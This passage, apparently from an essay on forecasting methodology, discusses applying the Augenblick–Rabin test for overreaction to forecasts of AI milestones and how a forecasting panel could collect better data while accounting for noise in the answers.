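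Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their test until total movement across all questions reaches 3. That takes about 34 independent questions if each starts at 10% and runs until it resolves, or about 300 if each starts at 1%, like the superforecasters' forecast of AGI by 2030. The number of separate events matters, not the number of forecasters. AI milestones are not very independent, because one good model can bring several of them forward at once. Metaculus stores full distributions for many AI questions, so someone could assemble such a set now, though most of the questions would be short-range.

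The panel could supply better data if the Forecasting Research Institute asked its impact question a third time, because researchers could then check whether each person's first revision predicts the second. Random noise in the answers would make the two revisions look negatively correlated even if nobody overreacted, so the institute would first have to measure that noise, for example by asking some panelists the same question twice in a week with little AI news.
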